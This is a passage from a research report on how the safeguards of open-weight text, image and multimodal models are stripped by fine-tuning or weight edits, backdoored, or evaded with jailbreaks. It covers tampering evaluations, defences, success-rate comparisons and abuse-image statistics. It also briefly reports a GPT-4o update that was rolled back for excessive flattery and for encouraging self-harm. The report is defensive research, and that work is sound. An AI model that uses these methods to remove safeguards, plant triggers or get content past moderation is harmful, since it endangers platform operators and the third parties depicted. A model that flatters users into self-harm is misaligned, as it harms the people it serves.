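SHACE, the researchers' own method, leaves the 30 most stable parts of the network alone and makes the erasure elsewhere. They found that these parts stay close to their original state through ordinary fine-tuning, so an erasure stored there tends to come undone. Without that protection, the rate on standard prompts rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning. Protecting 30 randomly chosen parts kept it to 4%, but the rate on recovery prompts was then 42%, so choosing the most stable parts seems to matter mainly against determined users.

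The dog photographs represent an honest user who wants pictures of a pet. An attacker would train on the erased subject, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor similar methods can guarantee protection against that. The attacker's case is more important because people already use altered image generators to make abusive pictures.

### Evidence from text-only models

Researchers have studied text-only models much more thoroughly than multimodal ones. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes early experiments on them. One undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing, and another needed only about 100 examples.

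An adversary may not need to train a model to remove its safeguards. Kuo and colleagues tested small edits to the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The unedited model complied with 13% of harmful requests. For 85% of the requests, at least one of 96 edited versions complied, so a single edited version would comply with fewer.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight text models, five of which had extra defences against tampering or other attacks. The researchers made 40 attempts to tune each attack to each model. They scored how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answered harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For every model, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a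 tenth.

Accidental damage appears in text models as well. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), harmful requests succeeded more often after researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on mathematics problems, sentiment labels or computer code. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work showing that some harmless examples do much more damage than others, as in the audio experiments. A dataset may therefore be unsafe to train on even if a person has read it and found nothing objectionable.

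### Testing for tampering before release

In a tampering evaluation, a developer tries to remove its own model's safeguards before release, then measures what the altered versions can do. Tests of the unaltered model only show how it behaves with its safeguards in place, and an adversary will use it without them.

The first decision is which changes to simulate. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend a wide range:

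- harmful fine-tuning, and direct edits to the weights
- changes to the model's internal activations while it runs
- removing parts of the network, or compressing the weights
- merging the model with another, or training a new model on its outputs
- inserting a backdoor

They also distinguish four kinds of adversary, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to organisations with as much expertise and computing power as the developer. Even ordinary users can get a model that took skill to alter, because anyone can download a copy once a skilled team has published it, as with the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face.

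The evaluation should then report the most harmful result, not the average. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain that a failure that happens by accident once in a million times can happen every time if an attacker controls what causes it. With *θ* for the original weights and *a*(*θ*) for the weights after an attack *a*, the measure in TamperBench is:

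worst case = the highest harm(*a*(*θ*)) over all attacks *a* for which ability(*a*(*θ*)) ≥ 0.9 × ability(*θ*)

Suppose three attacks on a model produce harm scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 and barely affect its abilities, while a fourth scores 0.95 but halves the model's ability. The fourth doesn't count because a badly damaged model may comply with every request without giving useful help. The worst case is 0.8, because an adversary would choose the most effective attack that leaves the model capable. The average of the first three scores, about 0.37, would make the model look much safer than it is.

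Concordia AI and Z.AI describe tampering tests as a way to put an upper limit on what users could extract from a model, but the limit holds only if the testers try at least as hard as the adversary. A determined adversary who has the weights for years may find an attack that the developer missed, so the worst case in a report is only the worst that the testers found.

Developers also need to compare the altered model with models that people can already download. If it is no more dangerous, releasing it adds little risk. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

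Few developers report such tests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families and six image and video generators for *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The table shows how many mentioned each safety measure.

| Safety measure | Ten widely downloaded model families | Six image and video generators |
|---|---|---|
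| Removing unsafe training data, or similar | 6 | 2 |
| Training for tamper resistance | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering evaluation | 1 | 0 |
| Staged release | 0 | 0 |

The only reported tampering evaluation was for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a text-only model. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of it for misuse in biology and cybersecurity and reported that these versions did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. Gemma 3, the VLM that Gulati and Raval altered, was among the models whose reports did not mention a tampering evaluation. The count dates from October 2025 and excludes later releases. Some developers may have run tests without describing them, but someone choosing a model cannot rely on undisclosed tests.

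A useful evaluation of a VLM would have to put harmful requests in pictures as well as in text, and alter the encoder and connector as well as the language model. Gulati and Raval's results suggest that a text-only evaluation could miss most of the damage.

### Training a model to resist tampering

TAR, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to make refusals survive harmful fine-tuning. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training:

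1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on harmful examples.
2. Measure how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would work less well.
4. Penalise any loss of ordinary ability, and repeat.

The quantity to minimise is roughly:

total error = harm after a simulated attack + *λ* × loss of ordinary ability

The aim is to find weights that are hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. The weakness is that the developer can simulate only some attacks, and an adversary can use others.

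Later tests found that TAR gave only partial protection. Hossain and colleagues included the TAR developers' own model among their 21, and its worst-case score was also above 0.74. Kuo and colleagues tested a small edit, a kind of change TAR was not designed to resist. The edit raised compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 26% in a model trained with TAR, compared with a rise from 13% to 85% without it.

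SEAM, a more recent defence, instead prepares the weights so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities. Kuo and colleagues edited the weights without fine-tuning, which avoided this damage and raised compliance from 2% to 73%. They also found that such defences generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions.

Casper and colleagues found that defences perform much worse in independent tests than their developers report. Papers often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In independent tests, the best defences lasted several hundred steps, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the same figure. Even several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a defence that lasted that long would discourage casual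 users more than determined ones.

All these results are for text-only models. For image generators, ResAlign and SHACE try to make erasure last through ordinary fine-tuning, and *GIFT* (2025) proposes a defence against malicious fine-tuning. It is unclear how well TAR would protect a VLM. A developer who simulated attacks only on the language model would not have prepared for an attack through the encoder or connector.

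### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous information. An adversary who removes the model's refusals must then supply the missing knowledge. This approach is the most promising defence so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that it can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training.

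O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for text models. The resulting models resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

Filtering seems to work best for whole areas of technical knowledge and has been less successful with narrow scientific topics and general tendencies such as producing abusive language. OpenAI researchers also found one version of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Even a successfully filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues' model could answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers.

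The evidence on data filtering is much weaker for multimodal models. Casper and colleagues list filtering across different kinds of data as an unsolved problem. The reports for FLUX and Wan, two of the six image and video generators, mention safety filtering in one to three sentences, which is too little to judge how well it worked. A VLM's developer would have to filter images as well as text, and might also have to check the data used to train another company's vision encoder.

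Filtering the training data can also remove abilities that honest users need. The photo site wants a model that recognises forbidden pictures, and a model trained without similar pictures may do this badly. An image generator doesn't have to recognise such pictures, so its developer can filter more strictly.

### Staged and restricted release

If a developer cannot make the safeguards last, it can still control who gets the model and when. Hosting sites can delete a model that turns out to be dangerous, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Concordia AI and Z.AI therefore base the release decision on the risk from altered versions as well as the original:

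- If the risk is broadly acceptable even without safeguards, the developer publishes the weights.
- If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, it gives access in stages or to approved users.
- If the model crosses a limit set in advance, such as one for help with biological weapons, it suspends the release.

Z.AI took the middle course with GLM-5.3. In August 2026 the company cited the risk of misuse and let selected security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from a framework that Z.AI helped write, so it shows that a major developer was willing to delay a release, but not how much safer the delay made the model.

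Staged release works the same way for a VLM or an image generator as for a text model. It gives the developer time to see how people misuse the model and to improve the safeguards, but its protection ends when the weights become public. Restricted downloads protect the weights less well than access through a service, because one approved user can leak the files.

Casper and colleagues also discuss ways to let people run part of a model. The developer could keep some layers on its own server, but this slows the model down, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption could let people hold a model that works only with the developer's cooperation, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than even a small VLM has. Under either arrangement, users could not run the whole model independently, so it would no longer be open-weight in the usual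 sense.

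## How the harm compares with inputs that get past safeguards

Keeping a model's weights private does not prevent misuse, because anyone who can send the model text, pictures or sound can try to get past its safeguards. Input-level evasion changes only the input, not the weights. Its success rate is a baseline for judging how much harm tampering adds. If uploaders can already get most forbidden pictures past an unaltered model, a backdoor adds little harm.

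### What input-level evasion is

The best-known form is the jailbreak, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as writing prompts that get around a system's safeguards so that it produces harmful content. With multimodal models, attackers can also alter a picture or recording slightly so that the model misreads it, or hide an instruction in it that the model follows as if the user had typed it.

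Jain and colleagues write the altered input as *X* + *δ*, where *δ* is a change that the attacker usually keeps too small for a person to notice. With *θ* for the original weights, *θ′* for altered ones and *T* for the addition of a trigger, the three kinds of misuse are:

- input-level evasion: *F*(*X* + *δ*; *θ*)
- safeguard removal: *F*(*X*; *θ′*)
- backdoor: *F*(*T*(*X*); *θ′*)

Only the backdoor requires a change to both the weights and the input.

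On the photo site, evasion means altering a forbidden picture until the public VLM answers "pass", whereas in a chatbot it means getting a harmful answer. Most published success rates are for chatbots, so they are only a rough guide to how often a moderation model would fail.

Researchers have studied attacks that use images or video far more than audio attacks. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio. In 36, the attacker could only send inputs and read the answers, while 16 assumed full access to the weights. Eleven of the 65 concern attacks on training, so these counts only approximately describe inputs that get past safeguards.

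### Current success rates

The best recent comparison is *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026). They tested four commercial multimodal models between October 2025 and January 2026, using 363 harmful scenarios written by experienced testers. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with a picture, in both English and Mexican Spanish. They counted an attack as successful if a human annotator rated the answer at least mildly harmful.

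| Model | English, text only | English, with a picture | Spanish, text only | Spanish, with a picture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% | 14.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% | 33.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% | 41.2% |

Adding a picture made little difference to most of the models. The language of the prompts mattered more, and Qwen Omni replaced Pixtral Large as the most vulnerable model in Spanish.

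Ford and colleagues report that success rates fell in three of the four model families compared with the previous generation. However, the earlier tests used only English. On English prompts alone, the rate fell from 62.4% to about 50% for Pixtral and from 38.6% to about 31% for Qwen, but only from 19.2% to about 18% for OpenAI's models. Claude's rate stayed at about 11%.

These figures are averages over fixed prompts, with one attempt each. An attacker who adapts to the model can succeed much more often. *Beyond Visual Safety* (2026) tested three attacks meant to make a model produce forbidden images. Against GPT-5, two succeeded 1.8% and 3.6% of the time, and the third succeeded 98.2%. The most effective evasion can therefore be as reliable as a good backdoor, even against a model that resists most attempts.

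Longer conversations also help attackers. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested open-weight models with text and found that attacks spread over several turns succeeded between 25.9% and 92.8% of the time, two to ten times as often as single prompts.

An attack's measured success rate can depend as much on how researchers judge the answers as on the attack itself. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three text-only models. One attack, which translated requests into less common languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. When another language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English.

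Repeated attempts raise the rate too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one success in *K* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 90 attempts about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. According to the language-model judge, Llama 2 never complied in the single-attempt test, but it complied at least once with half of the requests when they were repeated. Some of those successes may be judging errors, since the judge scored 100 responses to each request.

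### The three kinds of misuse side by side

| Question | Input-level evasion | Backdoor | Safeguard removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What access does the attacker need? | A way to send inputs; the weights help but are not essential | Control of the weights or training data, a victim who installs the model, and a way for the trigger to reach it | A copy of the weights |
| Who suffers? | The system's operator, its users and third parties | The system's operator, its users and third parties | Mainly third parties, such as people shown in fake sexual images |
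| How reliable is it? | From about 2% to 98%, depending on the model, the attack and the judge | Often above 95% for fixed outputs; much less for subtle changes and some image triggers | High in text-only models; few tests on multimodal ones |
| How long does it last? | Until the operator updates the model or adds a filter | Until the operator replaces or repairs the model | As long as anyone keeps a copy |
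| How many deployments can one act reach? | Every system with the same weakness | Every system that installs the altered model | Every computer to which someone copies the altered model |
| Who can notice? | The operator, from logs and strange inputs | The operator, by testing the model or comparing its weights | Often nobody, because the model runs in private |
| Who can fix it? | The provider of a hosted model; otherwise each operator | Each operator | Nobody can fix every copy |

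How well evasion can be countered depends heavily on who runs the model. A company that hosts its own model can watch for suspicious requests, block an account and update the model for everyone at once. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot make users install an update. A photo site that runs a public VLM on its own machines has to watch for evasion and install any fixes itself.

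### Tests of tampering and evasion on the same models

Studies that test both kinds of attack on the same models give the fairest comparison. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether tampering tests can put an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve through inputs alone. Testers can't find this limit by testing inputs, because they can't try them all and may miss the one that produces the worst answer. The limit from tampering tests would hold if tampering were always at least as effective as the best input.

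The researchers used eight methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a text-only model. This gave them 65 altered versions, including one that other researchers had published. They tested the versions against five input attacks and six kinds of tampering, using multiple-choice questions to measure how much of the knowledge came back. Guessing on these questions scores about 25%.

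The original model scored 70%. The best version from each suppression method scored between 24% and 32%. The strongest input attack raised those scores to between 27% and 39%, while the strongest tampering attack raised them to between 36% and 71%. In several versions, tampering recovered nearly everything the suppression had hidden. Tampering also took less compute than the best input attacks.

On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best of five input attacks. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private attack, supplied by the UK AI Security Institute and unseen by most of the researchers, on 60 versions. Tampering therefore gives a good conservative estimate of what inputs can achieve, but not a guaranteed upper limit, since the private attack did better on five versions.

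The study may also underestimate input attacks, because each one had to work for every question. An attacker who tailors the input to one request might do better. All the models came from one text-only model, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on VLMs, where an attacker can alter pictures as well as words. A developer who tests a VLM before release should therefore test for both weight tampering and input attacks.

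For backdoors, the closest equivalent is the jailbreak test in *BackdoorVLM*, which measured how often two VLMs complied with harmful requests before and after tampering. The unaltered LLaVA-1.5 complied with 35.6% of the requests and the unaltered Qwen2.5-VL with 7.5%. With the strongest triggers, the backdoored versions complied with nearly 100%. The backdoor therefore added more to the better-protected model, about 92 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL compared with 64 in LLaVA.

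The weakest image triggers added much less. In LLaVA, two of them left compliance slightly below the unaltered model's 35.6%, but in Qwen2.5-VL, the same triggers raised compliance from 7.5% to between 34% and 38%.

The unaltered models in this test received harmful requests with no attempt at evasion. Skilled jailbreaks would probably have succeeded more often, so the 64 and 92 points probably overstate how much the backdoor would help a skilled attacker.

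### A thousand forbidden pictures

The photo site example, which uses invented figures, shows how reliability, fixes and reach combine. Suppose people trying to get past the filter upload 1,000 forbidden pictures. If the site runs the public VLM, they get 5% through by altering the pictures. If it runs the stranger's backdoored model and they all know the trigger, they get 98% through.

The company behind the public VLM then publishes an update that cuts evasion from 5% to 1%. The update doesn't change the stranger's model, which has its own weights. Suppose that 200 sites are in the same position, each with 1,000 forbidden uploads, and that half of them switch to the updated public VLM.

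| Situation | Pass by evasion, public VLM | Pass by backdoor, stranger's model |
|---|---|---|
| One site, before the update | 50 | 980 |
| One site, after the company publishes the update | 10, if the site installs it | 980, unless the site changes models |
| 200 sites, before the update | 10,000 | 196,000 |
| 200 sites, after half of them switch | 6,000 | 99,000 |

The sites that do nothing account for nearly all the remaining harm from the backdoor. Warning them is difficult because there may be no list of who uses the stranger's model, and site operators who notice no problem have no reason to look for a warning.

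Evasion also reaches all 200 sites because they run identical weights. A picture that fools the public VLM on one site may fool it on the others if those sites ask it the same question. The backdoor does more damage in this example because it is more reliable and the update does not affect it.

The gap would be smaller if uploaders could try again. At 5% per attempt, someone who submitted new variations of one picture would have a better-than-even chance of getting one through within 14 attempts, and would need 77 to match the backdoor's 98%. This assumes the attempts are independent and the site does not block the account first. A limit on rejected uploads would therefore help against evasion but do little against a trigger that usually works the first time.

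The gap also depends on how many people know the trigger. If only ten of the 1,000 pictures carried it, the backdoor would let nine or ten of them through, compared with perhaps one without it. A backdoor whose trigger stays secret does little damage to a moderation system unless the attacker uploads many pictures.

### Attacks that need altered weights and crafted inputs

Some attacks combine tampering with specially made inputs. In the connector study by Wang and colleagues, the attacker tampered with the connector and also had to compute a special input for each use, but similar sounds and text worked nearly as well on a clean connector.

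The tampering reduced the access the attacker needed later. To attack the clean connector, the attacker had to adjust each input using detailed feedback from the model. With the altered connector, the attacker could prepare inputs without contacting the victim's system. The researchers also tried to find one reusable pattern that would work on the clean connector, but it never produced the target phrase with pictures or sound.

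Testers can distinguish tampering from an existing weakness by running the suspicious image through the original model. If the image gets past the safeguards equally well there, the weakness was already in the original, and switching back to it would not help. If the image works only on the third party's modified version, tampering is more likely, although honest fine-tuning can also create new weaknesses.

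Open weights can help attackers get past safeguards even when nobody has changed the weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Checking downloads for tampering does not prevent this.

### Documented harm

The clearest evidence of real harm concerns image generators that people have altered to make sexual images. According to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

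The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks child sexual abuse material online, found 6,310 AI-generated images of such abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). If the second half matches the first, the 2026 total will be nearly three times that for 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the organisation recorded age and gender.

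The victims include real children whose photographs have been manipulated. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes reports from British under-18s who believed that sexual images of them were fake or altered. InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), relaying a Guardian report, puts the number at 420 so far in 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. It adds that the count of 6,310 covers only still images, though the amount of video is also growing.

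These figures do not measure how much of the harm comes from tampering. The IWF counts AI-generated images regardless of which tool made them, so some may come from hosted services whose safeguards users got past, or from generators that never had effective safeguards. More searching or reporting could also account for part of the increase. The count is also a minimum, because it includes only images the IWF found.

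The evidence of harm from inputs that get past safeguards is still much stronger than the evidence for backdoors in multimodal models, which have no publicly documented malicious use. This may be partly because investigators can find and count abusive images more easily than a photo filter's errors.

Governments can act even when nobody can recall the models. InternetUA reports that Britain has banned both adapting AI models to produce child sexual abuse material and distributing the adapted models. The law applies to people whom a technical fix from the original developer cannot reach.

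### Whether permanence makes tampering worse

One argument for treating tampering as the greater danger is that nobody can undo it in every copy of a model. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then returned to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month.

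But this permanence comes from releasing the weights, whether or not anyone tampers with them. A person can keep an old copy of the public VLM and a jailbreak that works on it, and no later update will affect either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists both jailbreaking and fine-tuning as ways to get past the safeguards of released models.

Tampering still gives that person an advantage. A model without safeguards answers each new request directly, while a jailbreak may fail and need more work. An altered copy is also easy to share with people who don't know how to write jailbreaks. The argument is weaker for backdoors, because a site that discovers one can stop using the model immediately, so the danger lasts mainly on sites that never discover it.

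### Whether to count only the added harm

Another view is that only the extra harm should count. The marginal risk of a model is the risk that its release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other technology:

marginal risk = risk with the new model − risk without it

Jailbreaks pose a risk even without weight tampering. The NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, acknowledges that people may be able to get around the safeguards of closed models too. The best closed models are more capable than open-weight ones. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* puts the gap at less than a year and reports that it may matter in areas such as cybersecurity. For the most demanding misuse, someone who can jailbreak a leading closed model may gain little from an altered open-weight one.

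Existing defences also reduce the added risk. In an interview with Tech Brew (2024), the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani asked how far society's defences against voice cloning already deal with the new concerns from AI. If a bank would detect a cloned voice anyway, a better cloning model might do little extra harm there.

This approach prevents people from blaming a new model for harm that would have happened without it, but Bengio and colleagues call the estimates complex and dependent on context. Small increases in risk also compound. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5% over the one before, every release might look acceptable, but the total risk would rise by 63%. Developers therefore need to compare a new model with models from a fixed earlier date as well as with last month's.

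Two methods with the same success rate can also cause different amounts of harm. A jailbreak on a hosted service leaves a record, and the provider can close the account. Someone running an altered model on their own computer can produce thousands of images without either risk. A fair estimate of marginal risk would include how much harmful material each method lets people produce and how likely they are to get caught.

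For the photo site, the added harm is easier to define. It is how many more forbidden pictures pass the stranger's model than would pass the public VLM. The many altered image generators already in circulation do not affect this number, because they do not help anyone get a picture past the filter.

### Whether backdoors are practical

Some people may doubt that backdoors matter in practice, because the attacker has to get the altered model installed and then get the trigger into its input. An attacker who already controls the input may be able to evade the safeguards without a backdoor.

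The objection is convincing for some systems. A company that uses a VLM only to read its own scanned invoices gives outsiders few chances to insert a trigger. An attacker who publishes a backdoored model also cannot control who installs it, and may wait a long time for a useful victim. Evasion requires no such preparation, so an attacker with one target and one picture to upload would probably try evasion first.

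But many systems, including the photo site, public chatbots and many document readers, are built to accept input from anyone. An attacker can easily control the input to these systems, and evasion requires the same control. A backdoor also requires getting the altered model installed, but millions of downloads of altered models suggest that people often install them without much persuasion.

The attacker does not always have to supply the trigger. In the robot-control experiments, the trigger was an ordinary object in the camera's view, which somebody else could put there by chance. The invoice reader's backdoor could be set off the same way if the trigger were a common phrase or a particular supplier's name. However, a common trigger is easier to find, because ordinary use will sometimes set it off and produce errors that a careful operator might investigate.
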